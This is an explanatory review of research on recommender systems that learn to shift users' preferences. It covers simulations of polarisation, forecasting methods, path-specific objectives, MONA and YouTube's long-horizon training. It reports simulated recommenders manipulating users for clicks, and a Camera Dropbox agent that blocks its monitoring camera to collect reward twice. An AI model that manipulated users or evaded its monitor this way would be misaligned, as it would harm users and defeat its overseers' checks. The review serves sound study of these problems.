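Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the program multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1. The probability is capped at 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way. The rule simplifies a 2018 finding by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

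Suppose the factor is always 1.1. A feed that shows the strong-left user 30 left-wing posts gets 12 clicks on average. If it begins with seven right-wing posts, those get only 0.7 clicks on average, but they raise her probability of clicking on a left-wing post from 0.4 to 0.75. The other 23 posts, all left-wing, then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18. A myopic learner would never begin this way, because each right-wing post is less likely to get a click than a left-wing one.

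The learner was a Q-learning program with a discount factor of 0.999, so it valued later clicks almost as much as immediate ones. Companies would use a version with a deep neural network, but Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simple version because, with enough training, it provably converges on the best policy. The experiment therefore shows which policy is best in this small world, but not whether a commercial system would find such a policy.

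They evaluated the trained policy on 10,000 episodes with each user. In the first quarter of an episode, the policy showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, although these got few clicks. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the same for right-wing users, with left and right swapped. The policy followed the same three stages with users it had not been trained on, including one who clicked on half of all left-wing posts and 5% of the rest.

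The centrist received posts that matched his initial preferences. The polarisation rule applies only to left-wing and right-wing users, so no post could have changed him. He is a useful control because the odd sequence did not appear when the recommender could not influence the user.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that chose sources at random for the first third of the episode and then stuck with whichever had drawn the most clicks per post. It earned about as much reward as the trained policy, though it still polarised users slightly because its random choices included a few opposing posts. They find this worrying because training kept settling on the polarising policy when a less manipulative one was nearly as good. But the small difference also means that the incentive to polarise users was weak, even in a simulation built to contain it, and that a company in that simulated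 world could have banned the strategy with little loss of reward.

### Why changing the user is different from changing the reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans classify a recommender's changing its users as a form of transition tampering, because users' hidden opinions influence how the system's environment moves from one state to the next. They do not count it as reward tampering, even though a recommendation earns a reward only if the user responds. A system tampers with its reward function if it alters the rule that scores outcomes, as a cleaning robot would if it changed its settings so that dirty floors counted as clean. When a feed changes a user, a click is still worth one point, but the user, who is part of the environment, becomes more or less likely to click.

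The distinction matters for prevention because several proposed remedies for reward tampering work only if the hidden variable does not affect the next state. Users' opinions do affect it, through their clicks, and a recommender that ignored clicks would have nothing to learn from.

One remedy could still work in principle. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing those preferences doesn't increase the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. If the user became interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender, it would still show her little political content. To update the model without rewarding the recommender for its own influence, engineers would need to know how her preferences would have developed without the recommender.

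### Estimating preferences from past choices

Carroll and colleagues tried to use data that companies already have to predict, before launch, how a new recommender would change its users. These data include what the feed offered and what each user picked, but not what each user preferred.

They bridge the gap with an assumption about how people choose. If *u* is the user's preference vector, the probability that she picks item *x* is proportional to

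(the share of the feed that *x* makes up) × e^(β *u · x*),

where β measures how consistently she picks what she likes. Suppose a feed has equal numbers of two items, one worth 1 to her and the other worth 0. At β = 1 she picks the better item 73% of the time, and at β = 4 she does so 98% of the time.

A transformer takes the history of feeds and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's preferences at the next step. The choice formula turns this distribution into a prediction of her next choice. Training adjusts the transformer to raise the predicted probability of the choices she actually made, so it learns to estimate preferences from data that doesn't include them.

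To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program has it choose a feed, samples the user's pick from the predicted probabilities, adds both to the history and repeats. It then averages over many such simulated futures to get the expected preference shift. The forecasts are more likely to be accurate if the company's records come from many different recommenders, because the transformer then has examples of how users change under different feeds.

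Carroll and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, using 7,500 for training. The transformer estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of preference change. It also did well when the assumed values of β were moderately wrong. The method still needs a choice formula, because without one the same clicks could fit many different preferences.

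### Safe shifts and natural shifts

Even an accurate forecast of how users' preferences will shift doesn't determine which shifts a company should avoid. Carroll and colleagues choose a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust and flag any recommender whose users' preferences end up far from those shifts. They don't try to define bad shifts.

The crudest safe shift is no shift, which means judging the feed by the user's initial preferences. The other candidate is what Carroll and colleagues call natural preference shifts, ideally the changes a person would undergo if she knew about all the available content and could choose from it freely. Nobody can observe those changes, so the researchers use the changes that occur when the feed is random.

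They score each item that a user picks by three sets of preferences: those she has now, those she started with, and those she would have by now under a random feed. A feed that has barely moved her gets similar scores from all three. To train a recommender that avoids unsafe shifts, they replace ordinary engagement with the sum of the three scores:

*u*(now) *· x* + *u*(initial) *· x* + *u*(random feed) *· x*.

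They call this a penalised objective, since a recommender loses points for items that only the changed user would value.

### The same recommender with a short and a long horizon

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user whose preference points the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 in the opposite direction. Users start with preferences around 130°. How consistently they pick the items they value depends on β, which peaks at 1 near 80° and at 4 near 270°, so users near 270° are the most consistent and produce the most engagement. Users also tend to drift towards preferences that suit the content they expect to see.

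The researchers trained recommenders with discount factors of 0 (myopic) and 0.99 (long-horizon), both with and without the penalty. The learning algorithm, users and content were the same in every case. The table shows total scores per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

| Items judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
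| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The first two columns differ only in horizon, so comparing them can separate the two accounts. Long-horizon training raised engagement by 31%. However, the items users picked had a total value of about zero under their initial preferences, the same as items at a right angle to those preferences. The long-horizon recommender had gathered users in one small region of the circle, far from where they began. A random feed would have let most of them drift towards the other peak.

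The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. As in the football example, it could not have selected items to produce the shift. Only the credit for later engagement differed under long-horizon training, so it must have caused the further movement, as the convergence account predicts. But the myopic recommender's users made picks worth 5.71 by their current preferences and only 1.99 by their initial ones, which fits the sociotechnical expectation that myopic feeds already do much of the harm.

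The long-horizon recommender with the penalty had the highest sum, 16.05. This is partly to be expected, because the penalised recommenders were trained to raise exactly that sum. The more informative result is that the same objective worked much better with a long horizon than with a short one. A myopic learner selects items by their immediate score, without accounting for where they will lead the user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues more generally that a longer horizon helps a system avoid influence with delayed costs, provided the reward eventually reflects them. By this measure, shortening the horizon was a worse remedy than keeping it long and changing the objective.

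The remedy reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which was lower than under plain myopic training. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company that sells its users' attention would probably disagree. Even where engineers know how to write the better objective, somebody has to decide to accept lower engagement.

These recommenders trained on the simulated users' true responses, and the researchers scored them with the users' true preferences. A company would have to estimate both with the transformer. When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on the transformer's simulated users, the true sums were 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, while the transformer's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17. The estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly, but the estimate for the harmful one, trained without the penalty, was more than twice its true score.

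### Users designed to be manipulable

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. They made β highest near 270°, which built in a link between how predictable users are and how valuable they are to the platform. Their users also have to pick something from every feed, so they can't get bored and leave. Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise programmed the polarising reaction that their recommender exploited. These two simulations, like Krueger and colleagues' news feed, are not evidence about real users.

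A master's thesis with different rules got a different result. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, placed users on a scale from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). Posts near a user's position attract her and distant ones repel her. If *d* is the post's position minus the user's, her shift is proportional to

*d*(1 − *d*²),

which changes sign when the distance exceeds 1. A user at −0.5 moves right after a post at −0.3, but left after a post at 0.9. Users who see too many posts they don't like may leave for good.

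In this world, a long-horizon learner rewarded for clicks inferred each user's leaning and then served agreeable posts, rather than adopting the polarising strategy. It never showed posts from the far left or far right. Users' beliefs moved little on average but gathered around a few positions. Users clicked on 60% of its posts, against 61% for a simple rule that sampled different sources and then repeated the most popular one, so the learner may have missed a better strategy. Still, the result suggests that how much a recommender gains from opposing posts depends on how users react to them and whether they can leave.

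Sparr then changed the reward so that only clicks on far-left and far-right posts counted. The new learner drove most users to the two extremes, and users still clicked on 59% of its posts. It had the most trouble with centrists, about half of whom left. In this simulation, a recommender rewarded for all clicks had little reason to polarise users, but an owner who wanted them polarised could have done it with a loss of one percentage point in the click rate. The sociotechnical account describes that danger better than the convergence account does.

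Some of the assumptions that make manipulation optimal are less contrived than they look. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* considers a simplified user who has one of two sets of preferences and whom the system can move permanently from one to the other. It proves that if the best long-run average reward is higher after the move than without it, every optimal policy makes the move when the horizon is long enough. The cooking habit is an example. The assumption about reward is plausible, since it would be surprising if all preferences were equally profitable to a platform. The assumptions that need more support are that a feed can cause the shift, that the shift lasts and that training produces a policy that causes it.

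The users in all three simulations also never click strategically. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) analyses users who respond to the feed by gradually clicking less, until they stop altogether. These users can prevent their opinions from drifting in the long run, and those who care enough about keeping their original opinions are better off. A recommender would lose engagement by trying to shift such users' opinions, which weakens the incentive assumed in the other simulations.

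Differences like these are common in the field. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reviews earlier work and notes that modelling choices critically affect simulation results. Simulations can follow users for longer than most live experiments and can test feeds that no company would deploy, but their assumptions may not hold in reality.

### A random feed as the natural baseline

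The penalty in the study by Carroll and colleagues is only as good as its list of safe preference shifts, which they concede is incomplete. It would penalize a recommender for helping someone discover a new interest, because neither her initial preferences nor a random feed would have led her to it.

A random feed also influences users, in a way that depends on the available content. The simulation spreads items evenly around the circle. On a real platform, creators have spent years producing what earlier rankings rewarded, so a random sample of their posts would pass on some of those rankings' influence. If most of the posts were angry, the "natural" shift would be the effect of reading mostly angry posts.

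Few people would tolerate a random feed for long enough to reveal its lasting effects. In Sparr's simulation, users clicked on only 17% of randomly chosen posts, and all had left by the 80th post. A company could run such a feed briefly on a small group, but would have to extrapolate the lasting effects from the results.

Even a perfect estimate of natural preferences might not be a good guide. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. Left alone, he never tries, so he keeps the ambition. Serving his natural preferences is meant to prevent influence, but an assistant with that objective would urge him to become a poet and keep him at it after he had come to detest the work. An assistant that served his initial preferences would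 do the same.

Serving people's initial preferences can also hinder them from changing their minds. The same paper gives the example of Bob, who believes in conspiracy theories when the system first learns his tastes. If he later began to doubt them, a system that served his initial preferences would try to draw him back. Carroll and colleagues had added the three scores together partly to guard against such failures, since no single set of preferences seemed trustworthy enough to use alone.

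### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that all such baselines leave out what users think about the change. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a feed that gave him a taste for them would benefit him. People also care about how their preferences change, and may welcome a change they chose but resent the same change if someone else engineered it.

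Ashton and Franklin think penalising the wrong kinds of shift is promising, but they find the random-feed baseline inadequate. They think the only way to separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones is to learn the user's meta-preferences. The simulations support this view to some extent. The program did not represent whether users wanted to be moved across the circle, so the low scores that the long-horizon recommender received by their initial preferences show that the users changed a great deal, but not that they were harmed.

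The objection also shows that the user-tampering test is incomplete. If manipulation is influence that a system exerts because it serves the system's objective, and that users would not endorse, then the test addresses only why the system exerts the influence. Determining whether users would endorse it requires knowing their meta-preferences.

Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent as a practical measure. A recommender that could predict how an item would change a user's preferences could warn her first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show her what it has inferred about her tastes, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let her correct it. The warnings would require forecasts like those from Carroll and colleagues' transformer, so the two proposals are partly complementary. But the same forecasts would help a company manipulate its users,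 and Carroll and colleagues' unpenalised recommender learned to shift preferences through training on the transformer's simulated users.

Meta-preferences may be vulnerable too. Ashton and Franklin describe them as more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they accept that a recommender required to respect meta-preferences could try to change those first, and they leave open how easy that would be.

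*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on preference shifts that applies even when nobody knows which shifts are welcome. At each step, it measures the distance between the preferences expected under a new recommender and those expected under a baseline. One cap applies to the distance at any single step and another to the total over the whole period. The baseline need not be a random feed, and according to the paper, a suitable choice depends on the user's culture and stage of development. Unless the caps also varied with what users wanted, someone trying to become a keen cook would reach the limit as quickly as someone the feed was drawing towards conspiracy theories.

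## Training methods that remove the incentive to change users

Penalties and caps on preference shifts require someone to decide which shifts are acceptable, and each baseline proposed for that decision has problems. Two training methods try to avoid the decision by removing the later reward that a recommender could gain from influencing its users. Path-specific objectives exclude any reward that the system earns through changed preferences. MONA trains the system only on the immediate reward for each action, combined with an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be in the long run.

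### Delicate and stable states

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, calls part of a system's environment *delicate* if it is both subtle and manipulable. A part is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example of a delicate part. Other parts are easier to reward directly. For example, a company may know exactly what it is willing to pay for the bandwidth that its recommendations use.

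Something can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no correct ranking of political views, or it may be unethical to build one into software. Designers may have a ranking in mind but not trust themselves to describe it accurately. The law may also forbid the reward. For example, a trading program rewarded for moving a share price could be committing market manipulation.

Removing a system's incentive to influence a delicate state makes the system safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that behaviour aimed at something else is unlikely to have bad side effects on it. The three researchers compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right spots, but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They also compare it to a program that makes people type out a full command before it deletes their files, which protects them from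 accidents but not from an intruder. The method therefore suits states that are hard to damage by accident but vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

The researchers suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and others influence them in many different directions. Nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable, although one counterexample is enough to show that it is unstable.

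### Scoring a feed by preferences it did not change

An ordinary long-horizon recommender scores a sequence of posts *a* by the clicks *U* that it expects, given the preferences *Z_a* that those posts produce. A path-specific objective keeps the posts but substitutes the preferences *Z_d* that the user would have had under some default *d*. The two scores are

E[*U*(*a*, *Z_a*)] and E[*U*(*a*, *Z_d*)].

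*Z_d* doesn't depend on the posts under consideration, so the recommender cannot raise the second score by changing the user. In Everitt and colleagues' causal diagrams, the substitution removes the path from posts through preferences to clicks.

A comment on the forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* gives a numerical example. A site suggests five posts in turn, and a reader leaves if she doesn't click on a suggestion. She clicks on cat posts half the time. She clicks on the first panda post only 40% of the time, but reading it makes her so fond of pandas that she clicks on every later one. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so a recommender that maximises clicks shows her pandas. A path-specific recommender scores the posts as if her tastes stayed as they were. Under that assumption, she has a 40% chance of clicking on each panda post she sees,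 and the panda sequence averages only 0.66 clicks, so the recommender shows her cats.

The score can include clicks from later visits, so the method need not be myopic. The recommender can still gain by serving people well enough that they return. The score excludes only gains from changed preferences.

The default can take three forms. The most principled is a policy baseline, which simulates how the user's preferences would develop under a recommender that the designers trust. Designers who can't simulate this can use a rule for how preferences usually develop, or fix the preferences at their starting point. Everitt and colleagues take the last approach when they propose scoring clicks with a frozen model of the user's original preferences.

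Experiments alone generally cannot measure a path-specific score over more than one step. A company can observe readers who saw pandas and readers who saw cats, but never someone who has read four panda posts and still has the tastes of a person who read about cats. A programmer can create that combination in a simulator, but a real platform would have to infer it from assumptions about how posts, tastes and clicks affect one another.

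### Pushing a person into the river

The three researchers demonstrate the method in a small game in which an agent must reach an ice cream. If it takes the long path, the ice cream melts before it arrives. A person blocks the short path, but the agent can barge that person into the river. The rewards are:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1, and the game ends | 1, and the game ends |
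| Take the short path | Nothing happens | 10, and the game ends |
| Barge | 0, and the person falls into the river | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person out of the way, takes the short path and earns 10. The modified agent treats the person's position as delicate, so its training scores every plan as though the person had stayed on the path. Barging and then taking the short path is therefore worth 0, so the agent takes the long path, which is worth 1.

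In a game this simple, a penalty would work just as well. If the penalty for barging were 11, the ordinary agent's plan would score −1, so the agent would take the long path too. Path-specific objectives are meant for cases where nobody can set the penalty because nobody knows how bad each change in a person's beliefs would be.

The modified agent still responds to changes that it did not seek. If the person is already in the river, it takes the short path and earns 10. The researchers also tried an agent that acted at random 10% of the time and so sometimes barged by mistake. When it did, it used the open path. It earned 1.43 on average, or 0.9 after subtracting the fine for barging, which played no part in its training.

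A recommender could likewise follow tastes that a user developed elsewhere, if the default started from her current preferences. This partly answers Kasirzadeh and Evans's objection that a frozen model of the user goes out of date. But the recommender would also serve tastes that it had created by accident, as the agent did with the open path.

### The news feed over 100 runs

The three researchers then reran Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed with 100 random seeds and 2,000 steps per run. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought a service could fairly win return visits by being good.

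The incentive to change users came from population-based training, so the researchers changed the score used to decide which recommenders to copy. One version calculated the score as though users still had their initial interests. Another used the interests they would have developed under a random feed, and a third used a simple rule that slightly strengthened each user's interest in their favourite topic at every step.

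All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, though the random-feed version slowed it slightly more. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. The users, articles and learners were the same with and without the change, so the reduction supports the convergence account's claim that selection for later reward adds to preference shift, at least in this simulation.

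The mix of users changed as fast as before because the researchers had not protected loyalty. A designer who worried that some return visits were compulsive would have had to treat loyalty as delicate too. The method provides no way to make that choice, which *Path-Specific Objectives* describes as a complicated ethical decision.

Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, reduced drift early in the runs but led to more of it by the end. The method moves each recommender to a different copy of the audience after every step. This slowed learning, so users at first saw less of their favourite topics. The variety also acted as a regulariser, keeping the recommenders from fitting one set of data too closely, and they eventually became more accurate. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, and in this simulation each showing strengthens their interest.

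Swapping doesn't fully remove the incentive either. *Path-Specific Objectives* points out that each recommender regularly returns to audiences it has already influenced, so it can still get some of the benefit of that influence. The swapped audiences also become less alike over time, whereas a proper default would start each new decision from the same users as the real feed.

The researchers also ran a feed that chose topics at random and learned nothing. Users' interests still drifted somewhat, so those interests are unstable, and changing the recommender's incentives could not have kept them constant.

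### Why the effect can remain

An incentive helps explain why a system chooses an item, but the item affects the user in the same way whatever the reason. In the panda example, the path-specific recommender avoids pandas only because cat posts would get more clicks given the reader's original tastes. If she had initially clicked on panda posts 60% of the time, the recommender would have shown her pandas, and she would have become just as fond of them.

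That can be harmless when the subject is pandas, but *Path-Specific Objectives* raises the possibility that the posts a person finds most interesting, given her current views, would also radicalise her. A recommender that gained nothing from radicalising her would still select them for their immediate appeal. The paper calls this an incentivised side effect and leaves it to future research. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* cites evidence that people tend to follow even random recommendations closely, which suggests that a feed may influence them without a strategy for doing so.

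Everitt and colleagues replaced the term "control incentive" with "instrumental control incentive" to make this distinction clearer. They announced the change in reply to *Counterfactual control incentives*, in which Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argue that substituting the original preferences may fail to remove the incentive.

Their example is a mobile game that sells weapons. The game pits a new player against a stronger opponent who has an expensive weapon, so that the player blames his defeat on not having one. Suppose he knows at first that a cheap sword and an expensive mace are equally good. Losing to an opponent with a mace convinces him that maces are better, and watching the opponent also teaches him how to fight with one.

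To score this match by the player's original beliefs, the system has to predict what he would buy if he had learned to use a mace but still thought it no better than a sword. Its records contain no such player, because the belief and the skill always change together. A model in which beliefs determine purchases therefore fits the records no better than one in which skill does. If the system has learned the skill model, restoring the original belief doesn't change the prediction, and the system keeps promoting the mace.

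More varied data would help, but the prediction might then depend on a few unusual cases, such as an artist who never noticed which weapon was stronger and bought the mace for its looks. Feeds have a similar problem. A series of cooking videos can teach someone to cook while also building a habit of watching, and a model trained on clicks may be unable to separate the two effects.

When the substitution works, it also removes the incentive to influence users in ways they would welcome. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane and Ward (2023) applied path-specific objectives to deception in simple games. They point out that an agent trained this way will not deceive the person who gives it feedback, but it also will not try to teach, persuade or coordinate with that person. A language app trained this way would have no incentive to assign dull exercises that build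 a taste for harder texts.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The experiments on test-writing and loan decisions by Farquhar and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team led by the same Sebastian Farquhar, showed what its short-sighted half can prevent. The other half, approval, is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later. At each step, the learner maximises

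immediate reward + approval,

and gets no credit for rewards on later steps.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two sources of foresight. In ordinary reinforcement learning, foresight comes from optimisation. The learner discovers by trial and error which early actions lead to reward later, whether or not anyone understands why. Under MONA, foresight comes from the reward itself, which reflects a person's or another model's advance judgement of how useful an action will be. The learner can still carry out long plans, but training encourages only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

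A purely myopic recommender always shows football to a user who clicks on 60% of football posts and 40% of cooking posts, even if cooking is habit-forming for her. If she has said that she wants to learn to cook, an overseer might add 0.3 to the score of a cooking post, raising it to 0.7, above football's 0.6. If she hasn't said this and the overseer adds nothing, the recommender still shows football, although building a cooking habit would earn many more clicks over 1,000 visits.

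The overseer must base approval on what it expects an action to lead to, not on what happens afterward. Suppose a company asked users a month later whether they were happy with their feed, and used the answers as approval. A recommender could then score well by turning users into people who would say yes. Farquhar and colleagues note that the frozen-preference recommender is a special case of MONA. Its overseer is a model of the user's original preferences, and the real clicks don't affect the reward.

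The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, involves more steps than the other two. An agent on a four-by-four grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. It receives a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends once the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and receive the reward twice.

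The approval came from a policy that already did the job properly. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports these final results from the data that the team released for its neural-network agents:

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushes in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |

A short-sighted learner might avoid blocking the camera only because it rarely discovers that trick. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the trick and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it needed when trained from scratch. MONA therefore changed what training rewarded as well as what the agent explored.

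In another version of the experiment, the team added random errors to the approval and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. The errors made fully short-sighted agents less reliable at the task. Longer horizons restored performance but, beyond a certain point, also brought back the camera trick. Even with large errors, agents with horizons in a certain range did well without cheating. A designer would have to find that range without knowing how many steps the trick took.

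### What approval costs and what it misses

An agent trained with MONA misses strategies that the overseer cannot understand, including good ones. In a game against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A learner rewarded for moves that experts approved of would probably never have found it. In theory, MONA can match the best possible policy, but only if the overseer has perfect foresight.

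Because of this cost, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems. They advise developers to monitor for undesired behaviour first and correct any they find. They make an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor. Recommenders may be closer to this exception, because a gradual change in users' tastes can look like success in the engagement data.

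The learner can also still gain within a single step, for example by choosing items that look better to the overseer than they are, so the definition of a step matters a lot. If the site in the panda example chooses each post separately and the overseer adds nothing, the cat post scores higher, at 0.5 to 0.4. If the site chooses all five posts as one step, the panda sequence scores higher, at 2 clicks to 0.97. Training is equally myopic in both cases, but in the second, the change in the reader's tastes and the extra clicks fall within the same step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps so small that no single step can do unacceptable harm.

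Heath replaced the perfect overseer with an imperfect one made of two small models. One estimated the probability that an action led to the intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it led to cheating, and Heath used the difference between the two as approval. In the best run, Heath never observed the agent blocking the camera and scoring twice, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

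Heath's pilot used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that usually fails to push a box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat. It is therefore unclear whether learned approval prevents cheating or only prevents the agent from learning much.

### What a platform would need

Path-specific training requires a model of each user's preferences that the company can separate from her clicks. One commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* doubts that one person's past clicks are enough to build it. Recommenders supplement them with data from similar users, but many of those users have already been reading the feed, so their clicks mix original tastes with influenced ones. Learning from only the first post each person sees would avoid this mixing but discard most of the data.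 Carroll and colleagues used a transformer to estimate preferences as they change, but tested it on simulated users.

The company would also need a default that it had reason to trust. The news-feed experiment used random recommendations, which were easy to simulate. On a real platform, random recommendations would still expose users to the influence of whatever creators already produce. A company could use its existing feed as the default instead, but the score would count any influence that feed already had as natural preference change. If the default matched the new recommender's behaviour, the method would reduce to ordinary long-horizon training.

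MONA doesn't require a simulated default, but it needs an overseer who can foresee how items affect people. Human raters couldn't assess every recommendation on a large platform, so a company would have to train a model to imitate their judgement. Heath lists content recommendation as a possible application and thinks the main difficulty is creating an approval score that reflects real value to users rather than engagement.

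Even an excellent rater may miss the harm when judging items one at a time, because a single video about a conspiracy theory may do little even if 200 of them would change what someone believes. Farquhar and colleagues accept that each step toward a bad outcome could look like the best choice to a human. An overseer who saw the user's whole history might notice the pattern, but would then have to decide how much change was too much, a decision these methods were meant to avoid.

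Short-sighted objectives are most useful against strategies that give up clicks now to gain more later, such as showing pandas to someone who prefers cats. They do little about posts that attract clicks immediately and change people as a side effect. Plain myopic training also loses the benefits of planning ahead, while path-specific objectives and MONA are designed to keep some of them. No published study has tested either method on a live feed. Both methods also let the company decide what to protect and whose judgement to trust, and a company that earns money from attention has a reason to choose the settings that reduce clicks the least.

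## Long-horizon training at Google and YouTube, and the outside audits of YouTube

Google has tried long-horizon training on real users, unlike the experiments described so far, which used simulated users or none at all. Since at least 2011, its advertising engineers have judged some changes to search adverts by how people behave months later, which led the company to show fewer adverts. Since at least 2018, its subsidiary YouTube has trained some of its recommenders by reinforcement learning. YouTube's engineers reported that people watched more, but did not measure whether viewers' tastes had changed. Outside researchers have looked for such changes by tracing commenters, recording people's browsing, programming bots and building an imitation of the site.

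### How searchers learn to ignore adverts

Engineers usually test a change by giving one random group of users the new version and another the old one, then comparing the groups for a few days. These A/B tests work badly for effects that build up over months. For instance, people who see many poor adverts gradually learn to ignore adverts, which Google's engineers call ads blindness, while people who see good ones become more willing to click, which the engineers call sightedness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that running the test for longer doesn't isolate the effect, because it is small and seasonal swings or other updates can easily hide it.

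Their solution was to follow the test with a period in which both groups get identical treatment. If one group has spent three months with twice as many adverts as the other, and its members still click less once everyone sees the same pages, the difference must come from what they saw earlier. They also used a similar period before the test to check that the groups started out alike.

This method gives no result until the test is over. To track the change during the test, the team added another group that saw the new version, but drew its members afresh each day from a large pool of people who normally saw the old one. On any given day both groups saw the same adverts, but the original group had been seeing them for weeks and the added group only since that morning.

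The team plotted ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level and then flattened out. If *L* is the eventual change, the change after *t* days was roughly

*L*(1 − e^(−*kt*)),

with the same learning rate *k* for all ten. If half the change took four weeks, only 29% of it would have happened by the end of a two-week test.

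This is stronger evidence that a ranking system changed people than any simulation could provide, because Google randomly assigned real users to different treatments for months and then compared them on identical pages. The measurements cover groups rather than individuals, and they don't show exactly what changed in people's minds. Searchers may have learned that Google's adverts were seldom useful, which Freitas-Groff would call information rather than a new preference. But they chose differently when they saw the same page, so their preferences shifted in the broad sense.

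### A long-run measure that reduced the number of adverts

Suppose people click on each advert 5% of the time. A page with two adverts gets 10 clicks per 100 views and a page with four gets 20, so a short test favours four. If months of crowded pages reduce the rate to 2%, the four-advert page gets 8 clicks and a long-run measure favours two.

Google could not run a three-month study for every decision, so the team used the few it had to build a model that predicts long-run effects from short-run measurements. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the main drivers of these effects were the relevance of the adverts people had seen and the quality of the pages those adverts led to. In 2011 Google changed its advert auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two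 years, which Hohnhold and colleagues describe as good for both users and the business.

Google chose these policies partly because of how they would change users. In a causal diagram, a path leads from adverts through users' willingness to click to revenue, so there was an incentive to influence users. The engineers saw this incentive through the longer measure and acted on it by showing fewer and better adverts.

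A path-specific objective, which is designed to protect users from influence, would have removed that incentive. In this example, it would have scored the four-advert page as though people still clicked on each advert 5% of the time, so the crowded page would have scored higher and users would have seen more adverts.

The case therefore counts against the claim that foresight is dangerous in itself. The outcome depended on which changes in users were profitable. Searchers lose nothing by ignoring an advert and can tell after clicking whether it was useful, so the way to make them more willing to click was to show them useful adverts. Users have no such protection when a cooking habit brings in clicks whether or not they are glad of it.

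The result also doesn't fit the sociotechnical expectation that a longer horizon alone changes little. Google still sold adverts, and measuring effects over a longer period changed its policy in users' favour. However, people searched for the better policy here, rather than a learning algorithm. They compared a few options, used models they could interpret and left changes to the page's design out of the model because those were much harder to predict. A learner choosing among millions of videos has far more ways to influence people, and engineers can't inspect each one.

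### A recommender that counts the next few hours

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes such a learner at YouTube. The learner used REINFORCE, the same algorithm as in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, to nominate videos for the homepage and the panel beside each video. It was one of many nominators, and a separate model ranked the videos they nominated.

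The state is a list of numbers that summarises the user's history. A neural network updates it with each video the user watches and takes account of the page, device and time of day. The action is a choice among millions of videos. The reward reflects several kinds of user activity, in proportions that the paper doesn't give, and is zero for a recommendation that the user doesn't click. Training credits each recommendation with

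*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …,

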